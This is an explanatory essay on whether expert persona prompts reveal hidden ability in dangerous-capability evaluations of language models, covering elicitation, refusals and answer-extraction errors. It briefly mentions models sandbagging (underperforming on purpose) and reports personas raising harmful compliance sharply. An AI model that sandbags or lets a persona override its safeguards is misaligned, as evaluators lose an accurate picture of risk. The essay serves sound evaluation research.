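# Persona prompts and hidden capability in dangerous-capability evaluations

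## Capability tests, elicitation and persona prompts

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as carry out a skilled cyberattack or help with biological weapons. The models tested are language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and are then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The accuracy of the test depends on how well the tester gets the model to show what it can do. One easy method is to tell the model to act as someone else, such as a leading expert, but researchers disagree about whether this reveals abilities that ordinary prompts do not.

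The simplest evaluations are question sets. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe how these are run at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Testers usually ask a model hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. Other evaluations give the model a whole task, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in software.

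According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies and governments partly rely on dangerous-capability evaluations when they decide on releases. Several developers have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds and commit the company to measures such as restricted access once a model crosses one. In practice, the argument is often about whether the tests can rule out a capability. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, report that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" level of biological misuse risk from their own evaluations. A little more hidden ability may make no difference for a model already in that position. It matters more for a model that seems to fall just below a threshold, because its developer may then release it with lighter safeguards.

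### What a low score shows

A high score on a capability test is stronger evidence about what a model can do than a low score. A model that breaks into a test server has shown that it can, but one that fails might still succeed with different prompts or tools, or with more attempts.

The point is easier to see in symbols. Write s(e) for the average score a model would get under a test set-up e, and let E be all the set-ups that a realistic attacker could use. What matters for risk is the highest s(e) anywhere in E. An evaluator who tries a single set-up, e0, learns s(e0) and nothing else. The elicitation gap is the difference:

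gap = (highest s(e) in E) − s(e0)

If e0 is in E, the gap is zero or positive, so the recorded score is a lower bound. Casper and colleagues likewise describe the worst behaviour that testers find as a lower bound, and add that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

A test score is a lower bound on what a model can score, but it can overstate the model's skill. For example, multiple-choice questions sometimes let a model find the right answer by a shortcut, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. In practice, evaluations have also missed abilities. *The Elicitation Game*, which tests elicitation methods on models with deliberately hidden abilities, notes many cases in which people elicited previously unsuspected abilities from models, sometimes long after release. Models can also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging.

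### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, published guidelines for elicitation that give three reasons for measuring more than the model's performance as it stands. If the model leaks or its developer publishes it, someone may fine-tune or otherwise modify it. Many users will try many prompts and tools, and nobody can predict how far the cleverest of them will get. A developer could also have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while leaving the underlying ability intact.

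The elicitation method that takes the least work is changing the prompt. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts that encourage strategic thinking or break a task into parts. Evaluators can also prompt a model for a chain of thought, which is reasoning it writes out before its answer. This helps because each step the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so it does not have to do a long calculation all at once.

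Worked examples take slightly more effort because somebody has to write them. The evaluator places solved cases before the question, and the model continues the pattern. This method is more effective than it sounds. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) note in *The Persona Selection Model* that Askell and colleagues used fourteen sample conversations to get assistant-like behaviour from a model trained only to predict text.

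Evaluators can also have the model answer the same question several times and pick the best answer themselves or with another program. Each attempt adds to the cost. Giving the model tools, such as a command line or web access, takes more resources because it requires engineering. So does the scaffold, the surrounding software that returns the results of each action to the model and lets it try again. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, usually takes the most resources because it requires data, computing power and the kind of access that outside testers often lack.

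AISI cites research estimating that elicitation techniques improve performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. This estimate covers elicitation techniques in general, so it is not evidence that any particular sentence in a prompt has an effect of that size.

A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the model was tested. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim with no account of elicitation is a claim about a testing configuration. They audited academic papers that apply language models to fields such as medicine and law. Among full-text articles on reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought by default, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

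Not every failure deserves the same effort to fix. METR calls a failure "spurious" if it has little to do with underlying ability and can be fixed by a small change that works on nearly every task. Examples include refusing on ethical grounds, doing half the job and suggesting that someone else finish it, and assuming that a human will carry out some of the steps. A "real" failure, such as reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses and had not tested whether the categories are valid, but the distinction is still useful here. A persona that fixed spurious failures would be one of several easy repairs, whereas one that fixed real failures would mean that evaluators had been underestimating models by leaving a one-sentence persona out of their prompts.

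### Why a persona might reveal ability

A persona prompt tells a model who to be, such as "You are an expert in chemistry". An expert persona is one whose stated expertise is relevant to the task. Persona prompts usually go in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's first message.

One reason to expect persona prompts to have some effect is the way developers train these models. In pre-training, a model first learns to predict text by a vast number of authors, good and bad. To predict a forum thread well, it has to reproduce a beginner's confused question as accurately as a specialist's reply. In post-training, developers then turn this text predictor into an assistant by training it on selected conversations and rewarding the responses they prefer. Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, argue that the model still predicts characters after post-training.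 In their view, the "Assistant" that users talk to is one of these characters, refined by post-training, and the model is related to it roughly as an author is to a character in a story.

An author can know more than a character does. Marks and colleagues imagine a character who states that water boils at 50°C. The author may believe this too, or may know the right figure and have written a character who gets it wrong. If some of a model's mistakes are of the second kind, a different character might not make them. Code is a more practical example. According to Marks and colleagues, models fresh from pre-training can write high-quality code but often produce something worse, because high-quality code is not always the most probable continuation.

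One can write the argument as a sum over possible authors a:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(a | question) × P(answer | question, a)

A persona prompt gives more weight to some authors and less to others. It raises the chance of a correct answer only if the authors who gain weight are more likely to be correct than those who lose it. (Marks and colleagues consider a strict version of this picture, in which all fine-tuning amounts to such reweighting, somewhat too strong for the evidence.) Calling the persona a leading expert may not help, because real experts seldom open a document by announcing that they are leading experts. The phrase may instead give more weight to people who claim expertise without having it.

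The counter-argument is that post-training already elicits the model's capabilities. Developers reinforce accurate, helpful and thoughtful responses and discourage inaccurate ones, so the default character is designed to give the best answer the model can. In the code example, Marks and colleagues describe post-training as drawing out the latent skill. Because the training consists almost entirely of the Assistant's side of conversations, anything new the model learns there may also be tied more closely to the Assistant than to a chemist persona created by a prompt.

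Some evidence from inside the models bears on both arguments. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three openly available models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, using five prompts per role and the same 240 questions for every role. They discarded answers in which the model had not taken on the role, and sorted the rest into full and partial role-play. For each role, they averaged the activations (the internal numbers a network computes as it processes text) within each group, which gave up to two vectors per role. They then looked for the directions in which these vectors differed most.

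The main direction was nearly the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and other fanciful characters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant was 0.03 from the professional end, on a scale where the full range of roles runs from 0 to 1. On the other leading directions, it was well inside the range. The researchers could also examine Gemma before post-training, and its directions were almost identical to those of the post-trained version. So the Assistant does look like one character among many, in a space largely formed during pre-training. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models to that character only loosely.

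Although this evidence favours the case for personas, the location of the expert roles does not. Researcher, analyst and consultant lie close to the default persona in the models' activations, and the models typically took on such roles while still describing themselves as AI systems. The prompt "You are a researcher" therefore moves a model only a short way. It is hard to say how much a short move matters, because the directions that Lu and colleagues found account for only about a fifth to a third of the variation in activations on ordinary chat responses, and much of the remainder probably reflects the content of the answer.

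Lu and colleagues also tested models while keeping their activations within the Assistant's normal range. On four benchmarks, covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, the best settings did not lower Qwen's or Llama's scores, and some settings raised scores slightly. Those models evidently did not need to leave that range to do as well as they usually do. But the experiment compared restrained models with unrestrained ones and did not test an expert persona on the same benchmarks. None of the three models in the study was a frontier model, and none was running as a reasoning model.

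The counter-argument seems stronger for ordinary questions, where developers have every incentive to make the default character as good as they can, than for the questions in a dangerous-capability evaluation. Developers discourage harmful answers as well as inaccurate ones, so the default character may answer questions about weapons or cyberattacks less well than the model could. A persona might recover some of that lost performance, but it may do so by making the model more willing to answer rather than more skilled.

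### Three meanings of a higher score

If a model scores higher with an expert persona than without one, and the difference is not due to chance, one possible explanation is that the persona improved the model's reasoning, so that it worked out or recalled something it would otherwise have got wrong. The argument about authors and characters predicts this kind of gain. It would mean that the earlier test underestimated the model's ability, and that a threshold that seemed safely distant might not be.

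A higher score can also come from fewer refusals. Imagine a test of 100 questions on which a model without a persona refuses 20 and gets 48 of the other 80 right. With the persona it refuses 5 and gets 57 of the other 95 right. The score has gone from 48% to 57%, yet the model is right on 60% of the questions it answers in both cases. Nothing here suggests better reasoning. (A careful evaluator would compare only the questions answered both times, since the refused ones may have been harder or easier than the rest.)

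Personas can shift compliance. When Lu and colleagues prompted three models to play characters likely to go along with harmful requests, the models gave harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same requests without the character. These characters were chosen for their bad behaviour, and roles close to the Assistant very rarely led to harmful answers, so a sober expert persona should have a much smaller effect. However, if the scoring counts every refusal as a wrong answer, even a small drop in refusals can look like a gain in ability.

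For that reason, *FUSE* (2026), a framework for dangerous-capability evaluations, measures a model's knowledge separately from its resistance to misuse and from how harmful its answers are. A model may contain hazardous knowledge but refuse requests for it. Evaluators can also test a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the safeguards that produce refusals. Most of this kind of gain should disappear in that version. A drop in refusals is still worth reporting, as a finding about safeguards rather than capability.

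The remaining possibility is that the persona produces a style that graders prefer. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four ways of prompting on 1,140 open-ended questions, using 38 expert roles in six domains. Overall differences were small. The expert roles made answers seem more expert and structured but less readable and direct. They did best on advisory questions in medicine and psychology, while plain prompts often did better on questions that called for a concise explanation. The same answers would therefore score higher under a marking scheme that rewards professional presentation and lower under one that rewards brevity. Style can hardly affect the score on a multiple-choice test where a program checks only the letter.

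## Separating the persona from the rest of the prompt

To measure what a persona adds, an evaluator has to compare two prompts that differ only in the persona. People who add a persona to a prompt often also describe the task more fully, ask for careful reasoning or add a turn of conversation, and any of these changes could raise a score without the persona. Two studies that reported very large gains, one from 2023 and one from 2026, show how hard it is to separate these effects afterwards.

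### The role-play result of 2023

In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran what they believed was the first systematic study of how role-play affects reasoning. "Zero-shot" means the prompt contains no worked examples. They tested GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time, on twelve question sets. Six sets contained arithmetic word problems, two tested common sense, and the rest contained small puzzles, such as working out a date or tracking who holds which object after a series of swaps.

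The researchers used a two-round dialogue as their prompt. They first wrote a message that gave the model a role. For arithmetic, it made the model an excellent maths teacher and the user one of its students. They had the model reply several times and kept the reply they found most immersive. They put the message and the chosen reply before every question, so the model always saw a conversation in which it had already accepted the role. The baseline prompt contained only the question.

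Role-play raised accuracy from 53.5% to 63.8% on AQuA, a set of 254 algebra problems with five answer options each. On Last Letter, where the model has to join the last letters of several names, accuracy rose from 23.8% to 84.2%. Role-play scored higher than the bare question on ten of the twelve sets and was within 0.3 percentage points of it on the other two, where both scored 97% or more.

Kong and colleagues also tried adding "Let's think step by step" to the question without a role. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on six of their twelve sets.

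| Question set | Question alone | "Let's think step by step" | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last Letter | 23.8 | 53.2 | 84.2 |
| Coin Flip | 55.2 | 98.8 | 89.4 |
| Object Tracking | 38.7 | 73.5 | 67.7 |
| AQuA | 53.5 | 53.9 | 63.8 |
| SVAMP (school arithmetic) | 75.3 | 76.3 | 83.8 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 76.0 | 79.6 | 78.2 |

Last Letter, Coin Flip and Object Tracking were the only datasets on which GPT-3.5 did not write out its reasoning unprompted. Role-play raised scores on these by 41 points on average, compared with about 3 points on the other nine. Kong and colleagues concluded that the role implicitly triggers a chain of thought. A model playing a teacher explains its answer, and the explanation supplies the intermediate steps. In their Last Letter example, the model gave a wrong answer with no working when asked the bare question, but as a teacher it went through the names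 one at a time and answered correctly.

If this reading is correct, the largest gains had little to do with expertise. A plain request for reasoning did better than the role on Coin Flip and Object Tracking. It did much worse on Last Letter, but the gap shrank to 3.4 points (92.0% with the role, 88.6% with the plain request) when the researchers sampled ten answers per question and took the most common one. On AQuA, the same procedure cut the role's lead from 9.9 points to 3.1. An evaluator who asked for reasoning and sampled more answers could therefore have achieved most of the role's gains on these two sets.

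The result also applies less to newer reasoning models. GPT-3.5 sometimes needed prompting to reason, but a reasoning model does so by default, which leaves much less for a persona to trigger. Even among models of the same period, others gained far less on Last Letter, with 7 points for Llama 2 70B and 3 for Vicuna 33B.

### What the role-play prompt added besides a role

Kong and colleagues built up the AQuA prompt in stages, which shows where the 10.3-point gain came from. Telling the model only that it was a maths teacher raised accuracy to 57.1%, or nine more correct answers than with the questions alone. Describing the teacher as excellent and the user as a student gave 60.2%. Moving the role into its own turn, with a reply from the model, gave 61.4%. The final 2.4 points came from adding a sentence to the reply, an enthusiastic invitation to explore the wonders of mathematics together.

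The bare role accounts for about a third of the gain. The rest calls for caution, because adding a sentence with no mathematical content in the last stage raised the score by six questions out of 254, and an effect of that size could easily be due to chance or sensitivity to wording.

The researchers considered whether a longer prompt might explain the improvement. On Last Letter, putting the role message and the question in a single turn gave 60.8%. Adding a generic reply from the model, at three lengths, gave between 69.4% and 75.6%. The reply they had chosen gave 84.2%, although it was shorter than all the generic ones. They concluded that immersion in the role mattered, not length.

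The experiment is evidence against length as the explanation, but the chosen reply also restated the task, which was to make a new word from the last letters of several words. The generic replies did not. A version that accepted the role without restating the task scored 74.2%, within the range of the generic replies, so restating the task explains the last ten points at least as well as immersion does. All of these prompts also kept the teacher message, so the experiment didn't test how well the task description would work without a teacher.

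Some of the other roles were hardly personas. For Coin Flip, the model played the coin. For Object Tracking, it played a recorder who records the whole series of swaps, which is close to an instruction to write down every step.

Comparing roles on AQuA, all in the two-round format, is more informative about expertise. The maths teacher scored 63.8% and a mathematician 60.2%. A police officer and a farmer each scored 59.8%, one fewer correct answer than the mathematician. A doctor (56.3%) and a writer (55.5%) also scored above the bare question, and only a careless student (51.6%) and a maths rookie (45.3%) scored below it. Relevant expertise added between nothing and a few points here, and much of the gain appeared with any competent role in the same format.

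### A gain of 44 points

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested expert roles on 20 models and seven benchmarks and reported gains of up to 44 points. The models ranged from 2-billion-parameter open models to GPT-4.1, and none was a reasoning model. The prompt named an expert role and asked the model to use that expertise to think step by step. The role came from a list of eight or was suggested by the model, and it appeared before the question, after it, or both. For each model and benchmark, the main results compare the best combination with two baselines, the question alone and the question followed by "Let's think step by step".

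The second baseline already asks for step-by-step reasoning, so a gain over it should not come merely from that request. The persona prompt beat the better of the two baselines in about two-thirds of cases. But the 44-point gain comes from one model on one benchmark. Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 20.87% on AQuA with the bare question, 23.23% with the step-by-step request and 67.32% with a role. No other model gained more than 9.5 points on AQuA over its better baseline, and five of the 20 did worse with a role.

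The baseline needs explaining. AQuA has five options, so guessing gives 20%, and Gemma 3 12B scored barely above that. The same model scored 86.2% on school arithmetic with the bare question, and its smaller predecessor, Gemma 2 9B, scored 54.72% on AQuA. Either Gemma 3 12B could do almost no algebra without an expert persona, or the grader was misreading its answers.

### Could answer extraction explain the gain?

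A model's response to a multiple-choice question is often several paragraphs long, and a program has to find the chosen letter in it. Khan and colleagues describe a rule that takes the earliest token that fits the answer format, such as a capital letter from A to E. (They also mention scanning in reverse when no phrase like "The answer is" appears, so the exact procedure is unclear.)

An earliest-letter rule fails when a model reasons before it answers. If a response begins by noting that option A is too small and ends by choosing D, the rule records A. A grader that records A for almost every question will mark the model correct roughly one time in five, when the right answer is A, so a model that solves most of the problems will appear to be guessing. A prompt that makes the model state its answer first would correct the score without changing the model's skill.

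The effect can be as large as the one Khan and colleagues report. Let p be the share of questions that the model really answers correctly, f the share of responses in which the grader finds the intended answer, and c the chance that a misread response counts as correct anyway. Then:

recorded score = f × p + (1 − f) × c

If p is fixed at 70% and c at 20%, the recorded score is about 23% when the grader reads 6% of the responses properly and about 67% when it reads 95% properly. These are the two scores in question, and the model's ability is the same in both cases.

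This is an inference, since Khan and colleagues did not analyse errors, but several of their other results also suggest it. On OpenBookQA, a set of short common-sense questions with four options, Gemma 3 12B scored 85.39% with the bare question and 32.80% when asked to think step by step. An earliest-letter rule would produce this drop if the model answered easy questions immediately but wrote out its working when told to. The placement of the persona also affected scores more than it should have. With the "mathematics educator" persona, the model scored 58.66% on AQuA when the role came after the question, 50.79% when it came before, and 23.23% when it appeared in both places. It is hard to see why repeating a persona that unlocks algebra would suppress that ability.

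Some scores were far below chance. When playing a poet, Gemma 2 9B got 3.94% on AQuA, or ten correct answers, while guessing would give about 51. A grader that finds no valid answer in most responses would produce a score that low, but ignorance alone would not.

The gain also shrank when the researchers fixed the output format. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they told the models how to set out the answer, and Gemma 3 12B scored 86.10% in algebra without a role and 86.60% with one. Its results on the six other topics were mixed, ranging from an 11-point rise in intermediate algebra to a 7-point fall in number theory. The half-point gain in algebra is far smaller than the earlier 44-point gain, though the comparison is imperfect because MATH is not multiple choice.

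Some evidence points the other way. The paper prints one AQuA question that Gemma answered legibly but wrongly with both the bare and step-by-step prompts, and correctly with a role. On RACE-h, a reading test, the model scored 23.70% with the bare question and 57.55% with the step-by-step request, the opposite of its pattern on OpenBookQA. Extraction errors probably account for most of the 44 points, but perhaps not all. Khan and colleagues have published their code and results, and rereading the responses behind those two AQuA scores would settle the question.

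Errors this large occur elsewhere. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of grading methods, reports that pattern-matching failed to find an answer in 0% to 98.7% of responses, depending on the model and the test. The rate never exceeded 4.9% for Gemma 3 12B, so that model can produce readable answers, and how often a grader misses them depends on the prompt and the rule as well as the model. In *ABCD* (2026), a single extraction rule worked on more than 95% of most models' responses but only about 70% to 80% for two DeepSeek models. A rule that takes the earliest letter is riskier than one that returns no answer when it fails, because it nearly always returns some letter, so its errors don't show up as missing answers.

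The same doubt applies to the losses in these results. With a role, Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 73.2% to 40.0% on OpenBookQA, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 88.6% to 36.8%. Khan and colleagues suspect that step-by-step wording is poorly suited to common-sense questions and that models may overthink them. The wording does seem responsible, through either overthinking or answer extraction, because the step-by-step request alone lowered Gemma 2 9B's score to 47.6%, while an expert role without that request left it at 88.8%. Phi-4 scored 6.8%, 40.0% or 52.6% with the same "polymath" role, depending on the role's position in the prompt.

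Khan and colleagues came closest to isolating the persona by testing the role without the reasoning request on six models and three benchmarks. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, all six models improved, by between 0.8 and 4.5 points. On AQuA, three improved, one did not change and two got slightly worse. On OpenBookQA, four got worse. These figures are biased in the persona's favour because they use the role and placement that had done best for each model. They are consistent with a small benefit on factual recall and show no sign of a large one.

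### The controls an evaluator needs

Each of these problems suggests a control. In the examples below, an evaluator is testing the persona "You are an expert in chemistry" on a set of chemistry questions.

| Control | What the evaluator does | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | Removes the persona sentence and leaves everything else, including any task description | Gains from the rest of the prompt |
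| Neutral text | Replaces the persona with filler of equal length and the same number of turns | Gains from a longer prompt or an extra turn |
| Irrelevant persona | Uses an expert in another field, such as tax law | Gains from playing any competent role |
| Reasoning instruction | Asks for step-by-step reasoning, with and without the persona | Gains from a chain of thought that the persona happened to trigger |
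| Identical answer extraction | Uses one format instruction and one grading rule throughout | Gains from answers that are easier for a program to read |
| Paraphrases | Runs many rewordings of an ordinary persona | Gains no larger than those from a change of wording |

A gain can pass one control and fail another, as in GPT-4o-mini's results on AQuA, also from Khan and colleagues. The model scored 67.3% with the question alone, 69.3% with the reasoning request, 79.9% with an expert role and 78.7% with both. The role added 12.6 points without the reasoning request and 9.4 with it, so little of the gain comes from the role triggering a chain of thought.

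However, the 78.7% came from the role of "literacy specialist". GPT-4o-mini scored 79.5% as a politician but only between 62.6% and 68.5% as a mathematician, no better than with the reasoning request alone. The gain therefore did not come from mathematical expertise. An evaluator who tried only the literacy specialist would have seen what looked like a real gain without knowing what caused it.

A single irrelevant persona is not enough, because it can bring its own effects. The poet that took Gemma 2 9B to 3.94% also took GPT-4o-mini to 20.1%, and a comparison with a poet would make almost any expert look good. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, found that irrelevant details in a persona could lower scores by almost 30 points. The fairest comparison is with several experts from other fields, described in the same sober words. If they do as well as the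 chemist, the persona may still have revealed ability, but the evaluator should credit role prompts in general and not chemistry expertise. (Any persona can help some models trained on another model's reasoning.)

Neutral text has a similar limitation, because filler may also help. The generic replies in Kong and colleagues' length experiment raised the Last Letter score by 9 to 15 points over the single-turn prompt. A fair test compares the persona with the filler and restates the task in both prompts or in neither.

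Answer extraction can be imperfect as long as it fails equally often in every condition. In the formula above, if f and c are the same with and without the persona, the recorded gain is f times the real gain. Grading errors can then hide part of a real improvement but cannot create a false one. Only a difference in f or c between conditions can do that, so evaluators should publish the failure rate for each condition separately. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which compares models in Korean and English, similarly reports extraction failure rates below 15% for every model and uses them to argue that the changes in ranking are not mainly artefacts.

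Having a language model read the response can reduce failures. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) first checks each multiple-choice response against a series of text patterns. A small model then reads the question and the response and returns the answer letter, with the pattern result used only as a fallback.

### Thirty ways of saying "a helpful assistant"

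Changing a few words in a prompt can move a score even when the meaning stays the same. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) measured this by giving seven models 162 personas, including professions, nationalities and political figures, and comparing them with two controls. One control was an empty persona. The other was 30 near-synonyms, consisting of "helpful assistant" and 29 GPT-4 paraphrases such as "capable aide-de-camp" and "fruitful facilitator". Every multiple-choice prompt ended with the same request to give only the letter, and the same code extracted the answers.

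The paraphrases mostly scored close to the empty persona, while scores for the 162 personas varied much more. For GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the best persona scored 38.56 points higher than the worst. So personas affect performance more than wording alone does, at least in those models. GPT-4 varied much less, with an average gap of 4.58 points between its best and worst personas across three benchmarks.

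An evaluator can also use the 30 paraphrases to test whether an expert persona has an effect beyond that of wording. If one expert persona, chosen in advance, is no different from the paraphrases, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of 31, so it has a 1 in 31 chance, or about 3%, of coming top. A score in the middle of the ranking is no evidence of anything beyond sensitivity to wording. The test requires 30 extra runs, which is practical for a multiple-choice test but may be impractical for a long task with tools. It also cannot separate expertise from the effect of leaving the model's default character, because all 30 paraphrases describe a character close to that default. Evaluators therefore still need the irrelevant experts.

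Wording also affects refusals, which can distort a capability score. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that refusal rates differed even among the paraphrases. With ordinary personas, one Gemma model refused 28.73% of prompts as a "black person" and 3.00% as an "african american person".

With these controls in place, expert personas did not do especially well. Luz de Araujo and Roth ranked all the personas on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with 57 subjects, by their average score across the seven models. The prompt without a persona ranked first overall. Experts did better in their own specialities. The psychologist ranked first on psychology, where the prompt without a persona ranked third, and the best law persona and the best technology persona also outranked that prompt in their own subjects. But on health questions, the prompt without a persona ranked first, and the eleven medical personas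 had an average rank of 58.6.

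## Choosing personas and knowing what gain to expect

Even with good controls, an evaluator has to decide which personas to try and how large a gain to expect. A test with a few hundred questions can miss a small gain, and a surprisingly large one may come from a fault in the set-up. The clearest evidence comes from questions with right answers, where a polished style doesn't raise the score. On these, sensible expert personas have usually changed average scores by no more than a point or two, while badly chosen personas have sometimes lowered them a great deal.

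### A study that reversed its conclusion

*Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?* (Zheng, Pei and Jurgens, 2023) is often cited for a null result, but it originally reported that adding a role improved performance by at least 20%. The study gave three open models 162 roles, made up of 112 occupations and 50 relationships such as friend or mother. Each model answered 2,457 questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, with each role and with no role.

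Even this version gave little support to expert personas. Relationship roles such as friend tended to do better than occupations, and matching the role to the subject of the question did not significantly raise scores. Telling the model whom it was talking to worked better than assigning it a role.

In October 2024, Zheng and colleagues released a new version of their paper, retitled *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, which reached the opposite conclusion. They tested 162 personas on nine open models with 2,410 MMLU questions, and no persona did significantly better than the prompt without one. Their main analysis covered six of the models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. A persona in the same field as the question raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

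The models and the prompts both changed between the 2023 and 2024 versions, so it is hard to say why the gain disappeared. The 2023 gain may have come from differences in the prompts other than the persona. The role prompts for two of the models also referred to a "role-playing context", which the control prompt did not mention. For the third model, Flan-T5, the role template had a separate slot for the answer options and the control template had none. That may be only a difference in notation, but a model that never saw the options would score badly with or without a role. In the 2024 version the two templates match except for the persona, so its null result deserves more weight.

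Later papers describe the work's findings differently. Khan and colleagues cite it as finding that roles such as "friend" and "teacher" do better than "helpful assistant". Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, list the 2024 version among papers that focus on the successes of role-play, although according to its full title, personas do not improve performance. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) more fairly describes the effects as small and hard to predict.

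### Nine models on 27 tasks

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed 21 earlier papers that used personas to improve performance, which they found by searching a large archive of language-processing research in October 2024 and then following citations. Fifteen had tested only OpenAI models, often without naming the version. Some lacked a baseline without a persona, and one used a stronger model to process the persona's responses. Expectations of a gain therefore rested on a narrow set of models and some weak comparisons.

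For their own experiment, published in August 2025, the researchers used nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. The 27 tasks contained 21,575 questions covering common misconceptions, school and competition mathematics, logic puzzles and 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

The researchers defined three measures. Write M(p, T) for the model's score on task T with persona p. The expertise advantage is the gain or loss from an expert persona:

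Adv(p, T) = M(p, T) − M(no persona, T)

Robustness is the worst result among personas that should make no difference, such as a name or a favourite colour:

Rob(T) = lowest Adv(p, T) among the irrelevant personas

Fidelity compares the order in which personas ought to score with the order in which they do score. It uses Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings:

Fid = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

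For example, a niche expert is expected to beat a focused expert, and a focused expert to beat a broad one. If a model scores 60% as a broad expert, 63% as a focused one and 62% as a niche one, two of the three pairs are in the expected order and one is reversed. Fidelity is then (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Luz de Araujo and colleagues argue that the expertise advantage should never be negative, robustness should be zero and fidelity should be positive. They do not require expert personas to improve performance, because a good model should show its competence without being asked to play an expert.

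Some of the expert personas were written by hand, one for each task, such as "You are an expert in biology". Gemma 2 27B generated the others, with three experts of increasing specialisation for each question. For example, a question might get an expert in history, then one in ancient history, then one in Minoan civilisation.

Depending on the model and the type of expert, these personas were neutral or helpful on 78% to 100% of tasks. That range includes tasks with no significant change, so it makes the personas look more helpful than they were. The best case was Llama 3.1 70B with focused experts, which improved on 37% of tasks and got significantly worse on none. Gemma 2 27B with niche experts got worse on 22% of tasks and improved on half as many.

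Across all the models, the expert personas tailored to each question produced significant gains, mainly the focused and niche ones. The handwritten experts, which are closest to what most evaluators would write, had a positive effect too small to be significant. Each step up in specialisation added about 0.8 percentage points. Each step from an unrelated field to a related one to the right one added about 0.2 points, so an expert in the right field seems to be worth about 0.4 points more than one in an unrelated field. The 2024 version of Zheng and colleagues' study found an effect of the same size for a matching field.

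The gains from tailored experts may not come entirely from the persona. A persona such as "an expert in elastic collisions" also contains a hint about which part of physics the question covers. One of the examples given to Gemma 2 27B, which wrote the descriptions, contained a stronger hint. It described an expert in applying information from a passage "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", on a task designed to test that skill. Gemma 2 27B was also larger than most of the models that received its descriptions. An evaluator could separate the effect of the hint from that of the role by giving the model the topic without a persona, for example "This question is about elastic collisions".

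The effects also varied by subject. In every model, expert personas helped or did no harm on history questions, but hurt or failed to improve performance on physics and engineering questions. Many dangerous-capability questions are technical, so the average gain across all subjects may overstate the gain on them.

### Irrelevant details

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found the largest effects when they gave models personas with details that should not matter: twelve names, such as Gustavo and Yumi, and six favourite colours. The worst of these personas differed significantly from the no-persona baseline on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of detail, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. Larger models were no more robust. Favourite colours affected Llama 3.1 70B, which did very well with focused expert personas, on 59% of tasks.

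Some of this is probably chance, because the measure picks the worst of several scores. If none of the six colours had any effect and each had an independent 2.5% chance of appearing significantly harmful, at least one would appear harmful on about 14% of tasks. That could explain the lowest figure but not the highest, and chance would not produce a drop of nearly 30 points. The researchers extracted answers by matching text patterns, so part of the largest drops may come from answers in formats the patterns missed.

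The researchers also tried to make the models ignore irrelevant persona details. In one method, the prompt stated that irrelevant attributes should not affect the answer. In another, the model answered without a persona and then revised its answer as the persona. These methods improved robustness and kept the expert's advantage only in the two models with 70 billion parameters or more. Overall, smaller models did worse with them, and it is simpler to leave the irrelevant details out of the persona.

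Demographic personas can lower scores even more. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) tested 19 personas based on race, gender, religion, disability and politics on 24 datasets covering subjects such as law, mathematics and programming. The researchers asked for working as well as an answer on the multiple-choice questions. On average, GPT-3.5 scored at least 35% lower, in relative terms, as a physically disabled person or a religious person than as "a human". It often declined to answer, saying that such a person could not do the task, although it rejected the same stereotype when asked about it directly. These refusals made up 58% of the errors for the physically disabled persona. For several pairs of personas, large gaps in scores remained on questions the model attempted in both roles.

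The model had the ability, since it answered far more of the questions correctly without these personas. The instructions probably contributed to the drop. One told the model that its responses should "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", and the other two also asked it to stay true to the role. If an evaluator tells a model to answer only as a particular person would, the instruction may hide the ability the test is meant to find.

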